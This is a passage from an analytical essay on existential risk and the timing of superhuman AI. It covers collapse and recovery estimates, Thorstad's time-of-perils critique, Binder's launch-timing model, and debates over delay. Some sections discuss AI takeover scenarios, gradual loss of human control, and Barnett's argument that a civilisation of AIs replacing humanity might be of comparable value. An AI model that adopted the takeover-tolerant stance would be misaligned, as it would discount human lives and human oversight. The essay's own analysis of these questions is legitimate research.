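Together, these factors make recovery roughly 3 to 90 times as fast, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years. Most of the gain comes from institutions and values, a factor Rodriguez called very speculative. Without that factor, recovery would take 1,100 to 18,000 years. She also gave a pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years, in case the first industrial revolution happened by luck.

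To get from a length of time to a probability, she compared it with the rate of natural extinction. Her figures match a race between two random events. If recovery takes *t* years on average and natural extinction takes *N* years on average, the chance that recovery comes first is

$$\frac{N}{N+t}$$

The survival of the genus *Homo* suggests that *N* is at least 870,000 years. If *N* is 870,000 years and *t* is 30,000 years, the chance is 97%. The shorter record of *Homo sapiens* alone guarantees only that *N* is above about 14,000 years. If *N* is that low, the chance falls to 32%.

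The choice of *N* matters less than the method's assumption that survivors who avoid natural extinction will eventually rebuild. The method allows for no permanent obstacle and no further human-caused disaster. It therefore largely excludes the case that matters for the timing argument, a society that survives but never recovers. Rodriguez has since become more pessimistic, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

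The physical evidence for recovery is better than the arithmetic. Survivors could melt down scrap metal instead of mining ore. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Coal is scarcer than it was, but a single surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. That mine would help survivors only if it still had coal after the collapse. Charcoal could replace some of the coal they lacked.

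Books and ruins don't guarantee that people will relearn a skill. Rodriguez notes that Roman concrete buildings stood in plain view for centuries after builders had mostly lost the technique. Islanders in Vanuatu lost the ability to make seagoing canoes and became trapped on their islands. Small populations are especially prone to losing skills, because most pupils end up less skilled than their teachers and there are few exceptional pupils to make up for it.

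Population may be a separate obstacle to recovery. *Irrecoverable collapse* draws on two papers in the anthology *Essays on Longtermism*, one by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears and the other by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden. Both pairs argue that populations don't automatically grow back, and Geruso and Spears add that technological progress depends on having many people. Rodriguez, by contrast, expected the population to rebound once survivors had farming and basic hygiene.

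Low birth rates today occur mostly in industrial societies and might not persist among subsistence farmers, but nobody has been able to observe such a case.

Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimates that going from hunting and gathering to modern industry would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. The estimate adds roughly 2,000 years to reach settled farming, 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial state and 500 to reach industry. The 2,500-year figure has the best support, from a study of 23 historical regions. These durations apply under favourable conditions and don't measure how likely each stage is. Jehn expects survivors to regain pre-industrial life if the environment is still sound. He is unsure whether they would industrialise again, because industrialisation arguably began only once, in Britain, and spread from there.

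Historical collapses are an imperfect guide to a worldwide one, because after a worldwide collapse there would be no intact society to copy. Roman, in *Theories and Models*, cites Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid, significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. That definition includes the fall of a regional empire whose neighbours carried on. Neighbours can greatly speed up development. Jehn notes that China cut farming's share of its workforce from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, using technology that other countries already had.

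Modern societies may also be less able to recover from collapse than older ones. *The people's history of collapse*, a review of a book by Luke Kemp, points out that a region specialising in one crop is in serious trouble when long-distance trade ends. Research cited by Jehn on 30,000 years of population declines found that societies with more frequent setbacks recovered faster, but industrial civilisation has had few setbacks.

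A civilisation that recovers could collapse again. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible civilisations over 1,000 years. Each uses up resources, collapses when they run out or when a random disaster strikes, lies dormant for some decades, and restarts with part of its original stock. In one scenario, the civilisation begins with 800 units and uses 1.3 a year, so it lasts about 615 years. After 70 dormant years, it restarts with 35% of its original stock, enough for about 215 more years. Across the scenarios, how fast resources were used and what fraction was restored mattered most.

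Blanco and colleagues chose most of these values by reasoning from the scenarios, not from observation, and civilisation in their model always restarts. The model therefore can't show how often a real civilisation would restart, but it does illustrate how depletion could make each later attempt shorter than the first. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* makes the related argument that every rebuilding uses up resources the next one would need.

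How much this matters depends on how often civilisations collapse. Suppose each attempt has an even chance of collapsing before superhuman AI arrives. If survivors always have a 90% chance of recovery, humanity has a 91% chance of eventually reaching superhuman AI. If the chance of recovery is 90% after the first collapse, 60% after the second, 30% after the third and zero after that, the total falls to 80%. At the 2% risk of collapse in the earlier example, a second collapse is so unlikely that it would hardly affect the total.

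Other scholars think civilization would probably recover from a collapse. William MacAskill takes this view in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), although *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video script based on his chapter about collapse, says recovery could take centuries. In his chapter for the collection *How Worlds Collapse*, Haydn Belfield also considers unrecoverable collapse unlikely. These views are compatible with a 90% chance of recovery, but the evidence can't really distinguish that from 70% or 99%.

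### Would a second attempt go better or worse?

There is even less evidence about *V*. Nick Beckstead argued in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) that a severe enough catastrophe could put civilisation on a worse long-term course, even without causing extinction. If so, survivors might rebuild all the technology and still have poorer prospects.

A rebuilt society could approach superhuman AI more carefully, since its people would live among the ruins of an earlier civilisation and might know what had destroyed it. Scarcer energy could also slow the growth of computing and leave more time for safety work. But surviving research papers might let them build powerful AI before they had institutions able to control it. Jehn makes a similar point about technology in general, that ruins might inspire imitation or serve as a warning.

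Political values are another worry. In the comments on *Irrecoverable collapse*, one reader feared that a catastrophe short of collapse could lead to global totalitarianism, or to worse values ending up in AI. He mentioned the view that the Second World War could have ended in a totalitarian world. The essay's author found it hard to see how a pandemic or nuclear war would produce a world government of any kind, but neither of them offered much evidence.

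Most research does not look beyond the point of recovery. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines recovery as regaining the level of technology at which a civilisation could cause its own collapse, so a civilisation that recovered would face that danger again. The essay also measures catastrophes in units of extinction and allows for values above one. In the share-lost formula, the value exceeds one when *V* is negative, meaning that the survivors' descendants create a future worse than none at all.

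In *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, MichaelA (2020) introduces a talk by Karim Jebari on how closely a recovered civilisation would resemble one that had never collapsed. MichaelA calls the question crucial and neglected, and it still is. Setting *V* at 0.9 reflects a mild suspicion that the second attempt would be worse, but someone who expects survivors to learn from the disaster could reasonably set it above 1.

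### What if AI takes over?

Unlike the disasters considered so far, an AI takeover is a transition risk, because it happens after superhuman AI has arrived. Matthew Barnett, a critic of proposals to delay AI, argues that a more important difference from other extinction risks is that AIs that replaced humanity could build a civilisation, spread through space, and have lives that matter morally, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilisation.

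The usual case for delay relies on Bostrom's reasoning that extinction forfeits an astronomically valuable future. Barnett objects that this reasoning values lives impartially, so it can't simply assume that only human lives count. He compares an AI takeover to the ordinary succession of generations, in which everyone alive dies and others carry on. He accepts that a takeover would be terrible for the people it killed, but he argues that advocates of delay also need to assume that a civilisation of AIs would be worth much less than a human one, and that they seldom defend this assumption.

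Let *w* be the value of the AIs' civilisation relative to a good human future. A takeover loses all of that future's value if *w* is zero, but only half if *w* is 0.5. A higher *w* therefore makes it more valuable to survive until superhuman AI arrives. With a 50% transition risk, each percentage point of survival before then adds half a point of expected value when *w* is zero and three-quarters of a point when *w* is 0.5. Barnett's objection therefore makes disasters that leave nobody behind look worse compared with a takeover.

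It weakens the impersonal case for delay less than one might expect. Suppose a ten-year delay lowers the risk of takeover by one percentage point. On the billion-year arithmetic used earlier, that reduction is worth about ten million years if *w* is zero and 100,000 years if *w* is 0.99, still far more than the ten years lost. Delay stops being worthwhile only if the AIs' civilisation is better than the human one, or less valuable by no more than about one part in a million. Barnett thinks either could turn out to be better and sees no reason to favour humans by default, but this uncertainty does not show that the two are equally valuable.

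One reply is that the AIs might have no experiences. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that an AI needn't be conscious to take over, only have objectives that conflict with ours, so its ability to seize control is no evidence that it is conscious. Barnett answers that many people who worry about AI risk are functionalists, who hold that consciousness depends on how a system processes information and not on what it is made of. On that view, future AIs could well be conscious. He also gives moral weight to preferences, which he expects advanced AIs to have. His critics question whether behaving as if it wants something is enough to give an AI moral weight, since a thermostat does that in a very minimal sense.

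Another reply is that even conscious AIs might devote the future to aims that nobody would consider worthwhile. Critics argue that the next human generation will share far more of our values than AIs would, because it will share our biology and culture. Barnett responds that developers train AIs on human data, so the AIs' aims wouldn't be arbitrary. That is fair, but AIs that had just killed or overpowered humanity would have shown little concern for others, which is at least weak evidence that they wouldn't build a worthwhile civilisation.

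Human survival may also matter in itself. Some people value the continuation of humanity and its projects, or feel obligations to past and future generations, and these values needn't reduce to total welfare. Growiec and Prettner count only human utility in their analysis, and in many of their cases a planner acting for humanity would rather not develop such AI if some extinction risk remained. Barnett considers special concern for the species arbitrary.

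In one world of his thought experiment, everyone alive enjoys a hundred more years in utopia, then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens inherit the Earth. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, but new humans replace them. He suspects that most people would choose the utopia. They probably would, but that choice also gives people alive now a century of happiness instead of two years of misery. It shows that people care about something besides the survival of the species, but not whether they also care about its survival.

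### Other possible inheritors

If humanity died out without AI successors, other intelligent life might eventually use the resources it left behind. Earth may stay habitable long enough for another species to develop technology, and civilisations elsewhere might reach the galaxies humanity could have reached. If such life recovered a fifth of the lost value on average, a 0.1% chance of extinction would reduce the expected benefits by 0.08%.

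Nobody knows whether a fifth is close to the right figure. Blanco and colleagues describe two common explanations for why we see no sign of other civilisations: intelligent life is rare, or technological civilisations don't last long. If either is right, there would be few others to use the resources humanity left behind. They also suggest that civilisations may be active only intermittently, which would make them hard to detect, so there could be more of them than the lack of evidence implies. An AI that took over and spread through space might claim resources that these civilisations would have used, so their existence is more certain to reduce the loss from a nuclear war or a pandemic than the loss from a takeover.

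## Would superhuman AI end the other dangers?

Surviving the arrival of superhuman AI is worth more if the good future that follows lasts longer, so its value depends heavily on how dangerous the world is afterwards. Aligned AI could plausibly make the world much safer. But even a much safer world could be too dangerous to last a million years, and nobody has shown that AI would lower the risk enough for it to last that long.

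The earlier billion-year arithmetic assumes that danger ends once superhuman AI arrives successfully. Some models of when to build superhuman AI make the same assumption, including one by Binder that Bostrom cites.

### What a safer century is worth

Let *v* be the value of one century of human life, and *r* the chance of existential catastrophe in each century, the same for ever. Treat every such catastrophe as extinction, so that nothing of value follows. Humanity gets the value of the first century only if it survives that century, which has probability 1 − *r*. It gets the value of the second with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on:

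$$V = v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots$$

Everything after the first term is the whole series again, multiplied by 1 − *r*. So *V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*), which rearranges to

$$V = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

At a risk of 20% per century, the expected future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risk unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v* + *V*, which equals *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

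$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

If the risk per century is constant, the benefit of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk leaves more to remove but proportionally less future to save. If the risk is 20% in every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds 0.1*v*, the value of ten years. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only the value of one century.

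The gain is larger if risk falls after this century. Let *r*ₗ be the risk in each later century. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/*r*ₗ, so the gain becomes *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*ₗ. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% per century afterwards, the same one-tenth cut adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000*v* = 20*v*. That is 200 times the gain when risk stays at 20%, although this century's risk and the work done to reduce it are the same in both cases.

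### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), used this result against people who think both that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. He argued that the first belief weakens the case for the second unless the time of perils hypothesis is true. He credited the model to Ord and Tom Adamczewski, but Adamczewski replied in the paper's EA Forum discussion that the model was entirely Ord's and that he had mainly written a longer exposition of it as an undergraduate.

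In the simple model, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth the same however high the risk is, but cutting it by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5*v* if the risk is 0.2% per century, but 0.005*v* if it is 20%.

Thorstad's later paper, *High risk, low reward*, tests more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5*v* when the risk per century is 20% and nearly 50,000*v* when it is 0.2%. In another version, people can lower the risk in every future century at once, and a 90% cut from 20% adds 45*v*.

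That last case is close to what people hope for from superhuman AI. Even permanently removing nine-tenths of all existential risk would leave a risk of 2% per century, which would give humanity about a 13% chance of lasting another 10,000 years.

Thorstad concludes that the time of perils hypothesis is the best way to reconcile high present risk with the astronomical value of reducing it, and that the perilous period must be short and the later risk very low. The table assumes a risk of 20% per century during the perilous period and shows the value, in units of *v*, of cutting this century's risk by one-tenth. The first column comes from the formula above, and the other columns are Thorstad's figures.

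| Later risk per century | 1 perilous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

(Thorstad's prose gives 160 for two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but this must be a slip, since his own table and formula give 16.)

He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of death every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die even if they make any one day safer, and might do better to enjoy the time left. If superhuman AI arrives within decades and does make the world safe, the length of the perilous period is a smaller problem for the timing argument. The level of risk after AI arrives is a harder problem for it.

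Thorstad examines three reasons why risk might fall (greater wisdom, economic growth and space settlement) and finds none of them strong enough. He notes in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks, but sets this possibility aside as too large a subject for the paper. His critique therefore shows how much the argument depends on superhuman AI, but not that AI couldn't end the time of perils.

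### How aligned AI could make the world safer

Some of the danger would go away without further effort. The risk of losing control of superhuman AI lies largely in the transition to it, and *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, points out that this risk may not persist once humanity has survived the transition. A commenter on Thorstad's EA Forum post adds that any hostile AI built later would face an existing AI that could match it and had a head start.

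Surviving the danger from AI isn't enough, though, because aligned AI would also have to deal with the other dangers. Ord's estimates imply a risk of about 7.4% per century from everything other than AI. If that risk continued, the average future would last about 12.5 centuries after this one, and cutting his present total risk of one in six by a tenth would add only about 0.23*v*.

*Duration of the time of perils*, an EA Forum wiki entry, quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's list of ways the other dangers could end, several of which are defences. Cheap, widespread detectors, barriers and sterilisation could stop a disease before it spread. Advanced technology could protect countries not involved in a nuclear war from the nuclear winter that followed. If people could make most goods locally, industry could recover from a disaster without waiting for global supply chains.

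AI could also help people make better decisions. Bostrom suggests that aligned superintelligence could advise on the likely consequences of decisions that affect the whole world, and help coordinate efforts to avoid war. Advice is more useful to a government that doesn't recognize a danger than to one that understands the danger and accepts it because most of the harm would fall on others.

Thorstad puts a rough limit on how much uniting all countries could help. A country with 5% of the world's people that cares only about its own citizens ignores 95% of the harm from a global disaster. A single actor representing all countries would therefore care at most twenty times as much about existential risk, which is a far smaller increase than the argument needs. But this limit applies only to how much governments care about the risk. Coordination could also remove the rivalry that leads them to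 build dangerous weapons.

Verified agreements might do the most to end the other dangers. A treaty against weapons of mass destruction is fragile when each side suspects the other of cheating. AI systems that both sides trusted could inspect laboratories and military sites continuously. Shulman imagines the same AI police systems enforcing such treaties for billions of years. If that worked, safety would no longer depend on every new generation of leaders choosing well, as it would if AI only gave them advice.

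Settlement beyond Earth would let humanity survive the loss of any one settlement. If ten settlements each had an independent 10% risk of destruction per century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be one in ten billion. But if there were also a 1% chance per century of a disaster that would destroy every settlement, the total risk would be about 1%, and adding more settlements would not reduce it below that.

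Thorstad expects early settlements to help mostly with natural disasters, which are a tiny part of Ord's total risk estimate. He doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against an AI that had taken over Earth, or that Mars would be safe from people capable of infecting everyone on Earth with a dormant virus. A commenter replied that settlements on Mars would have airlocks and close monitoring, which would make an epidemic harder to spread. Settlements around other stars would be better protected, because even light takes years to travel between stars. Thorstad thinks such settlements are many millennia away, but his timetable doesn't account for superhuman AI, which might make them possible much sooner.

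### Why the danger might remain

*Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023) lists 18 premises that people may need in order to believe that aligned AI will bring a long, safe and immensely valuable future. Several could easily be false.

Aligned AI would speed up research, including research that makes new weapons possible. Bernard argues that the world would then be safe only if future technology doesn't favour attack over defence, or if AI can stop people from using the weapons. Stopping them might require more surveillance than people would accept.

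Some defences against existential risks can be used as weapons. A system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, and Ord thinks developing such a system may be a bad idea for this reason. Thorstad uses the example against a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies devote more labour and research to safety until existential risk falls towards zero. Superhuman AI could supply far more research labour than Aschenbrenner had in mind, which would help a great deal where safety is short of researchers, but not where the safety technology creates a new danger.

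There may also be several powerful AIs. Bernard cites work by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggesting that a dominant aligned AI would probably withstand challenges from misaligned ones. That is less reassuring if no AI is dominant. Even AIs that faithfully served rival governments could help them prepare for war with each other. Bernard notes that AI might speed up arms races and so make great-power war harder to prevent.

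Another danger is misuse by whoever controls the AI. An AI can be aligned with a small group who want to rule everyone else. This is a particular problem for the treaty-enforcing systems in Shulman's list, because a system able to police the whole world for billions of years could also keep a tyranny in power for that long. This could cause lock-in, where later generations would find it very hard to change their situation. Permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe, so *r*ₗ has to include it. A world government could therefore lower the chance of extinction without lowering the total risk.

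People might also lose influence slowly, without a war or a coup. Companies, courts and governments could hand decisions to AI one at a time because AI made those decisions better and more cheaply. Each step might be sensible, and each AI might do what its owner asked. But people have influence partly because institutions need their work and consent. If institutions needed neither, people might no longer be able to change course. This argument is based on incentives, since no society has yet gone through the whole process. A gradual loss of influence also fits badly into a model with a fixed risk per century, because there may be no particular year in which humanity loses control.

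Even a good arrangement would have to last. An AI's aims could drift as people or other AIs modified it, and someone could corrupt it. There may also be dangers nobody has thought of.

Bernard shows how quickly such doubts multiply. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.56%. At 50% each, it would be 0.00038%. Bernard says these aren't estimates, because some premises may be unnecessary and many are related. For example, an AI that could prevent every pandemic could probably prevent many other dangers too. The 0.56% figure also isn't the chance that AI would make the world safe, because the list includes moral premises and premises about present risk.

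### Replies to Thorstad

Shulman's main reply is that lasting safety doesn't have to be certain. He thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach a robust and stable state, and that Thorstad's conclusion requires extreme confidence that it won't. Suppose there is a chance *p* that risk falls to *r*ₗ after this century, and that otherwise it stays at *r*. The gain from the cut is then

$$fr\left(\frac{p}{r_l} + \frac{1-p}{r}\right)v$$

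If the risk per century has a 50% chance of falling from 20% to 0.1%, a one-tenth cut is worth about 10*v*, half its value if the fall were certain. With a 1% chance, it is worth only 0.3*v*. But if the risk would fall to one in ten million per century, even a 1% chance of that makes the cut worth about 2,000*v*. Shulman is right that moderate doubt weakens the argument only a little. When the probability is very small, though, accepting the argument means letting a remote possibility of an enormous future outweigh everything else, which Bernard warns some people will find fanatical.

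Another commenter objects to the assumption of constant risk on statistical grounds. Since we don't know the true rate, surviving the next 79 centuries would probably mean the risk was lower than we feared, so we should expect the 80th century to be safer too. This is a sound point about forecasting, but it doesn't make reducing risk now more valuable. Suppose the risk per century is equally likely to be 40% forever or 0.1% forever. The average risk this century is about 20%, and the expected future is about 500 centuries. Multiplying these averages suggests that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 10*v*, but it is worth only 0.1*v*, its value in each case. The multiplication misleads because nearly all of the expected future comes from the low-risk case, where there is little risk to cut. For the cut to be worth more, risk has to be high now and low later in the same world.

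Commenters also disagreed about what to assume before considering any particular mechanism. One argued that risk was low for most of human history and seems high now, so a return to low risk is no stranger than a permanent rise. Another replied that if large changes are rare, the present level is more likely to persist, and that the hypothesis requires risk to fall both quickly and very far. He also doubted that such starting assumptions were worth much, because a forecast that ignores how technology will develop leaves out the main cause of the risk. I think the second commenter's argument is stronger.

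### How low the risk must stay

With a 20% risk this century, the value of a one-tenth cut depends on later risk as follows:

| Later risk per century | Average future after this century | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 years | 0.1*v* |
| 2% | 4,900 years | 1*v* |
| 0.1% | about 100,000 years | 20*v* |
| 0.01% | about 1 million years | 200*v* |
| 1 in 10 million | about 1 billion years | 200,000*v* |

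Cutting a 20% risk by one-tenth lowers it by two percentage points, so each point in the last row is worth 100,000 centuries, or ten million years. That figure matches the earlier arithmetic and requires a later risk of about one in ten million per century. If aligned AI lowered the risk only to 0.1% per century, a percentage point would be worth 1,000 years.

Cutting risk can be very valuable even if humanity is unlikely to survive a billion years. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001% risk every thousand years, which leaves only about a 0.0045% chance of lasting that long. The average future would still be about 100 million years, and the one-tenth cut would be worth 20,000*v*.

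Ending the danger takes more than a low risk. At any constant risk above zero, humanity's chance of surviving forever is zero. For that chance to be above zero, risk must keep falling fast enough that the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total. If risk starts at 20% and halves every century, the chance of surviving forever is about 65%. If it falls by only 1% of its level each century, the total is still finite, but the chance is less than one in a billion. In the EA Forum discussion, Thorstad similarly asks for a mechanism that would make risk fall quickly and indefinitely.

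The benefits could be enormous even if the danger never ended, provided that life became much better or more abundant soon after superhuman AI arrived. In Thorstad's models, value grows gradually from century to century. A commenter objected that humanity uses so little of the sun's energy that later centuries could be worth over a billion times as much as this one, and that growth might be very rapid before levelling off. Thorstad agreed that he hadn't modelled this pattern of growth.

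A much smaller jump in value makes a large difference. If every century after this one were worth 1,000*v* and the risk stayed at 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 80*v*. That is four times as much as in the original example, where risk falls to 0.1% and value stays the same. If value jumped and risk also fell, the cut would be worth about 20,000*v*.

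## For humanity's survival, is it safer to build it sooner or later?

Waiting is safer for humanity's survival as long as each extra year reduces the transition risk by more than it adds in other dangers. Published estimates of those other dangers are mostly below 0.1% a year, so even modest safety progress usually makes a later date safer. An earlier date becomes safer if the other dangers are much larger than that, if safety work stalls, or if a delay means somebody less careful builds it.

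### The best moment to launch

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom calls minimalist, assumes that people could launch superhuman AI whenever they chose. The chance of surviving a wait of *t* years is e^(−*ht*), as before. Transition risk starts at *R* and falls at a steady proportional rate *g*, the model's measure of safety progress, so after *t* years it is *R*e^(−*gt*). The chance of surviving both the wait and the transition is

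$$P(t) = e^{-ht}\left(1 - Re^{-gt}\right)$$

Write *x* for the transition risk that remains at a given moment. Over the next short stretch of waiting, safety work lowers it at a rate of *gx* a year. Meanwhile, other disasters threaten to end civilisation at rate *h*, but this matters only in the cases where a launch would have succeeded, so waiting costs *h*(1 − *x*) a year. The best moment comes when the gain has shrunk to equal the cost:

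$$gx = h(1-x), \quad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{h}{h+g}$$

Setting the derivative of *P* to zero gives the same answer. Putting *R*e^(−*gt*) back in place of *x* gives the length of the wait:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(\frac{R(h+g)}{h}\right)$$

If *R* is already below *h*/(*h* + *g*), launching at once is best. Otherwise, *R* affects how long people should wait, but not the level of risk at which they should launch.

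Suppose *R* is 20% and *g* is 10% a year. With a hazard rate of 0.1%, the best time to launch is when transition risk has fallen to about 1%. That takes 30 years and raises the chance of success from 80% to 96%. With a hazard rate of 1%, the best time is after about 8 years, when transition risk has fallen to 9.1%, and the chance of success is 84%.

| Launch after | Success if *h* = 0.1% | Success if *h* = 1% |
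|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 8 years | 90.3% | 84.0% |
| 20 years | 95.4% | 79.7% |
| 30 years | 96.1% | 73.3% |
| 50 years | 95.0% | 60.6% |
| 100 years | 90.5% | 36.8% |

In the 0.1% column, launching 22 years too early loses almost six points, while launching 20 years too late loses about one. If the hazard rate is that low, someone unsure of the right date should lean towards waiting. At 1% a year, a long delay is the worse mistake.

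A rate of 0.1% is already slightly above Ord's estimate for all risks except AI. The superforecasters' extinction figures for nuclear weapons and disease imply a rate of about 0.001%, at which the best wait would be 76 years.

Pessimism about safety research, meaning a low *g*, can support either a very long delay or none. With *h* at 0.1% and *R* at 20%, the best wait is 9 years if *g* is 50% a year and 79 years if it is 1%. Below 0.4% there is no reason to wait, because safety work reduces the risk from AI too slowly to offset the other dangers faced in the meantime.

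### How far the assumptions matter

The model assumes steady safety progress for simplicity, but some of the risk may be impossible to remove. Suppose that no amount of work can take it below 5%, and that the other 15 percentage points shrink by 10% a year. At a hazard rate of 0.1%, the best wait is then 28 years instead of 30, though the chance of success peaks at about 91%. The wait hardly changes because only the removable part of the risk is a reason to delay.

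If safety progress stopped for good, launching immediately would be best under the model, even at a transition risk of 90%. No civilisation can survive a constant hazard rate forever, so a 10% chance of success is better than none. But the model assigns no value to the time before arrival, and at an annual hazard rate of 0.1% a civilisation without superhuman AI could expect to last another thousand years. Someone who expects an astronomically large future may accept risking those years for a 10% chance of reaching it, but they would still need to be sure that nobody could restart progress on safety in that time.

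The pace of safety progress may also vary. Bostrom expects the fastest gains after developers have a system capable of AGI but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and then hardly any. If so, a year's delay just before deployment would improve safety much more than a year's delay now. It would also be harder to achieve, since a company would have to hold back a finished and extremely valuable product.

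The model also assumes that danger ends after a successful launch. If superhuman AI removed only a fraction *k* of the other dangers, each year of delay would add *kh* of avoidable risk instead of *h*, because the rest would remain with or without the AI. With *h* at 1% and *k* at one half, the best wait rises from 8 years to 14. So doubts about whether AI would make the world safe are a reason to hurry less.

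The assumption of a single decision-maker is the most worrying one. Binder points out that most actors care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals and descendants, than about humanity's. Their hazard rate is higher than humanity's, since a government can fall in a war that humanity survives. A government that faces a 1% yearly risk of destruction, in a world where humanity faces 0.1%, would launch after 8 years, at a transition risk of 9.1%, although humanity would do best to wait until that risk was 1%. Humanity's chance of success would then be about 90% instead of 96%.

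A race makes this much worse. Suppose the same government sees a 10% chance each year that a rival will launch first, and regards that as no better than destruction. Its *h* is now at least 10%, so it will accept a transition risk of up to 50%. With *R* at 20%, it launches immediately.

Binder also warns that publishing a safety technique could increase the total danger. If the technique lowers transition risk from 15% to 8%, the threatened government will launch, even though humanity would still do better to wait. But this warning doesn't follow from the model's assumptions alone. If risk would have kept falling without the technique, the government would have launched a few years later at 9.1%, which is worse than 8%. The technique does harm only if something better would have happened in those years, such as an agreement between the rivals or a launch by someone more patient.

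### Other estimates of what a delay buys

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, put rough numbers on the same comparison. McAleese guessed that superhuman AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that alignment research would need about 50 years to bring this close to zero. Each year of delay would therefore remove about one percentage point. Ord's figures for natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage add up to only about 0.003% a year, some 300 times less. McAleese concluded that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years without much state risk building up. (It would come to about 3%.)

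Dangerous new technologies are a stronger reason to hurry. McAleese combined Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for unforeseen or other human-made risks into about 8% over the century, close to the 10% for AI. That averages 0.083% a year, only a twelfth of the one percentage point a year that safety research is assumed to gain. The comparison favours delay unless the assumed gain is far too high, which it may be because it rests on a guess about how long alignment will take. McAleese expected the returns from safety research to diminish eventually, and so would not extend the thousand-year conclusion to a world where these technologies were arriving.

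Like Bostrom on nanotechnology, McAleese saw some reason to build superhuman AI before other dangerous technologies. But McAleese preferred to achieve that order by slowing the dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy known as differential technological development. This policy requires a good deal of cooperation, which McAleese thought war, worsening relations between great powers or the strains of climate change could make much harder.

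Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the transition risk far higher. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI development. Still, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that never creating smarter-than-human minds would be a great tragedy, and Yudkowsky recalls spending several years trying to hasten their arrival before he realized that alignment would not happen automatically. They think rushing would destroy both the benefits and the people hoping for them, and they call "now or never" a false dichotomy.

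Their conclusion follows easily from Binder's model if their estimate of the risk is right. With *R* at 99%, *g* at 10% and *h* at 0.1%, launching now has a 1% chance of success. Waiting 46 years raises it to about 95%. If safety progress is only 2% a year, the best wait is about 150 years, which gives an 82% chance of success. The argument is therefore mostly about *R* and whether safety research can make much progress while nobody builds more capable systems.

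Yudkowsky and Soares also answer people who want to hurry for the sake of the sick and dying. They argue that those people lose nothing from delay if superhuman AI would kill them anyway. Medical research could continue with help from AI built for narrow purposes, and people who died in the meantime could have their brains preserved in the hope of later revival. Preservation is unlikely to work, because nobody has revived a person from a preserved brain. But Yudkowsky and Soares need only show that these options together are better than a launch that would almost certainly fail, which is easy to show if they are right about *R*. They add that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to gamble with their families' lives.

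### The case for growing through the danger

Some economists have argued that faster technological progress is safer in the long run. In Aschenbrenner's (2020) model, richer societies spend more on safety, and existential risk may rise and then fall as people get richer. Economists call this a Kuznets curve. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) explains it with pollution: industrial growth makes the air dirtier at first, then makes people rich enough to care more about clean air and pay for it. Aschenbrenner concluded that faster growth through the dangerous period raises risk for a while but improves the long-run odds of survival.

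This doesn't always hold. In Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth*, catastrophe is unavoidable if risk rises too steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish too fast.

A later version makes the reasoning about speed easier to see. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a hazard rate δ(*A*) that depends only on the level of technology, *A*. The total hazard that humanity accumulates is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

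$$\text{cumulative hazard} = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{dA/dt}\,dA$$

Faster progress lowers the total risk by shortening the time spent in danger. If a dangerous stage of technological development carries a hazard of 0.5% a year and lasts 40 years, the chance of surviving it is 82%. Getting through it in 20 years raises that chance to 90%. The yearly risk may rise sooner, so people living through the acceleration could think it was making things worse. Stopping partway through the stage would make the hazard permanent.

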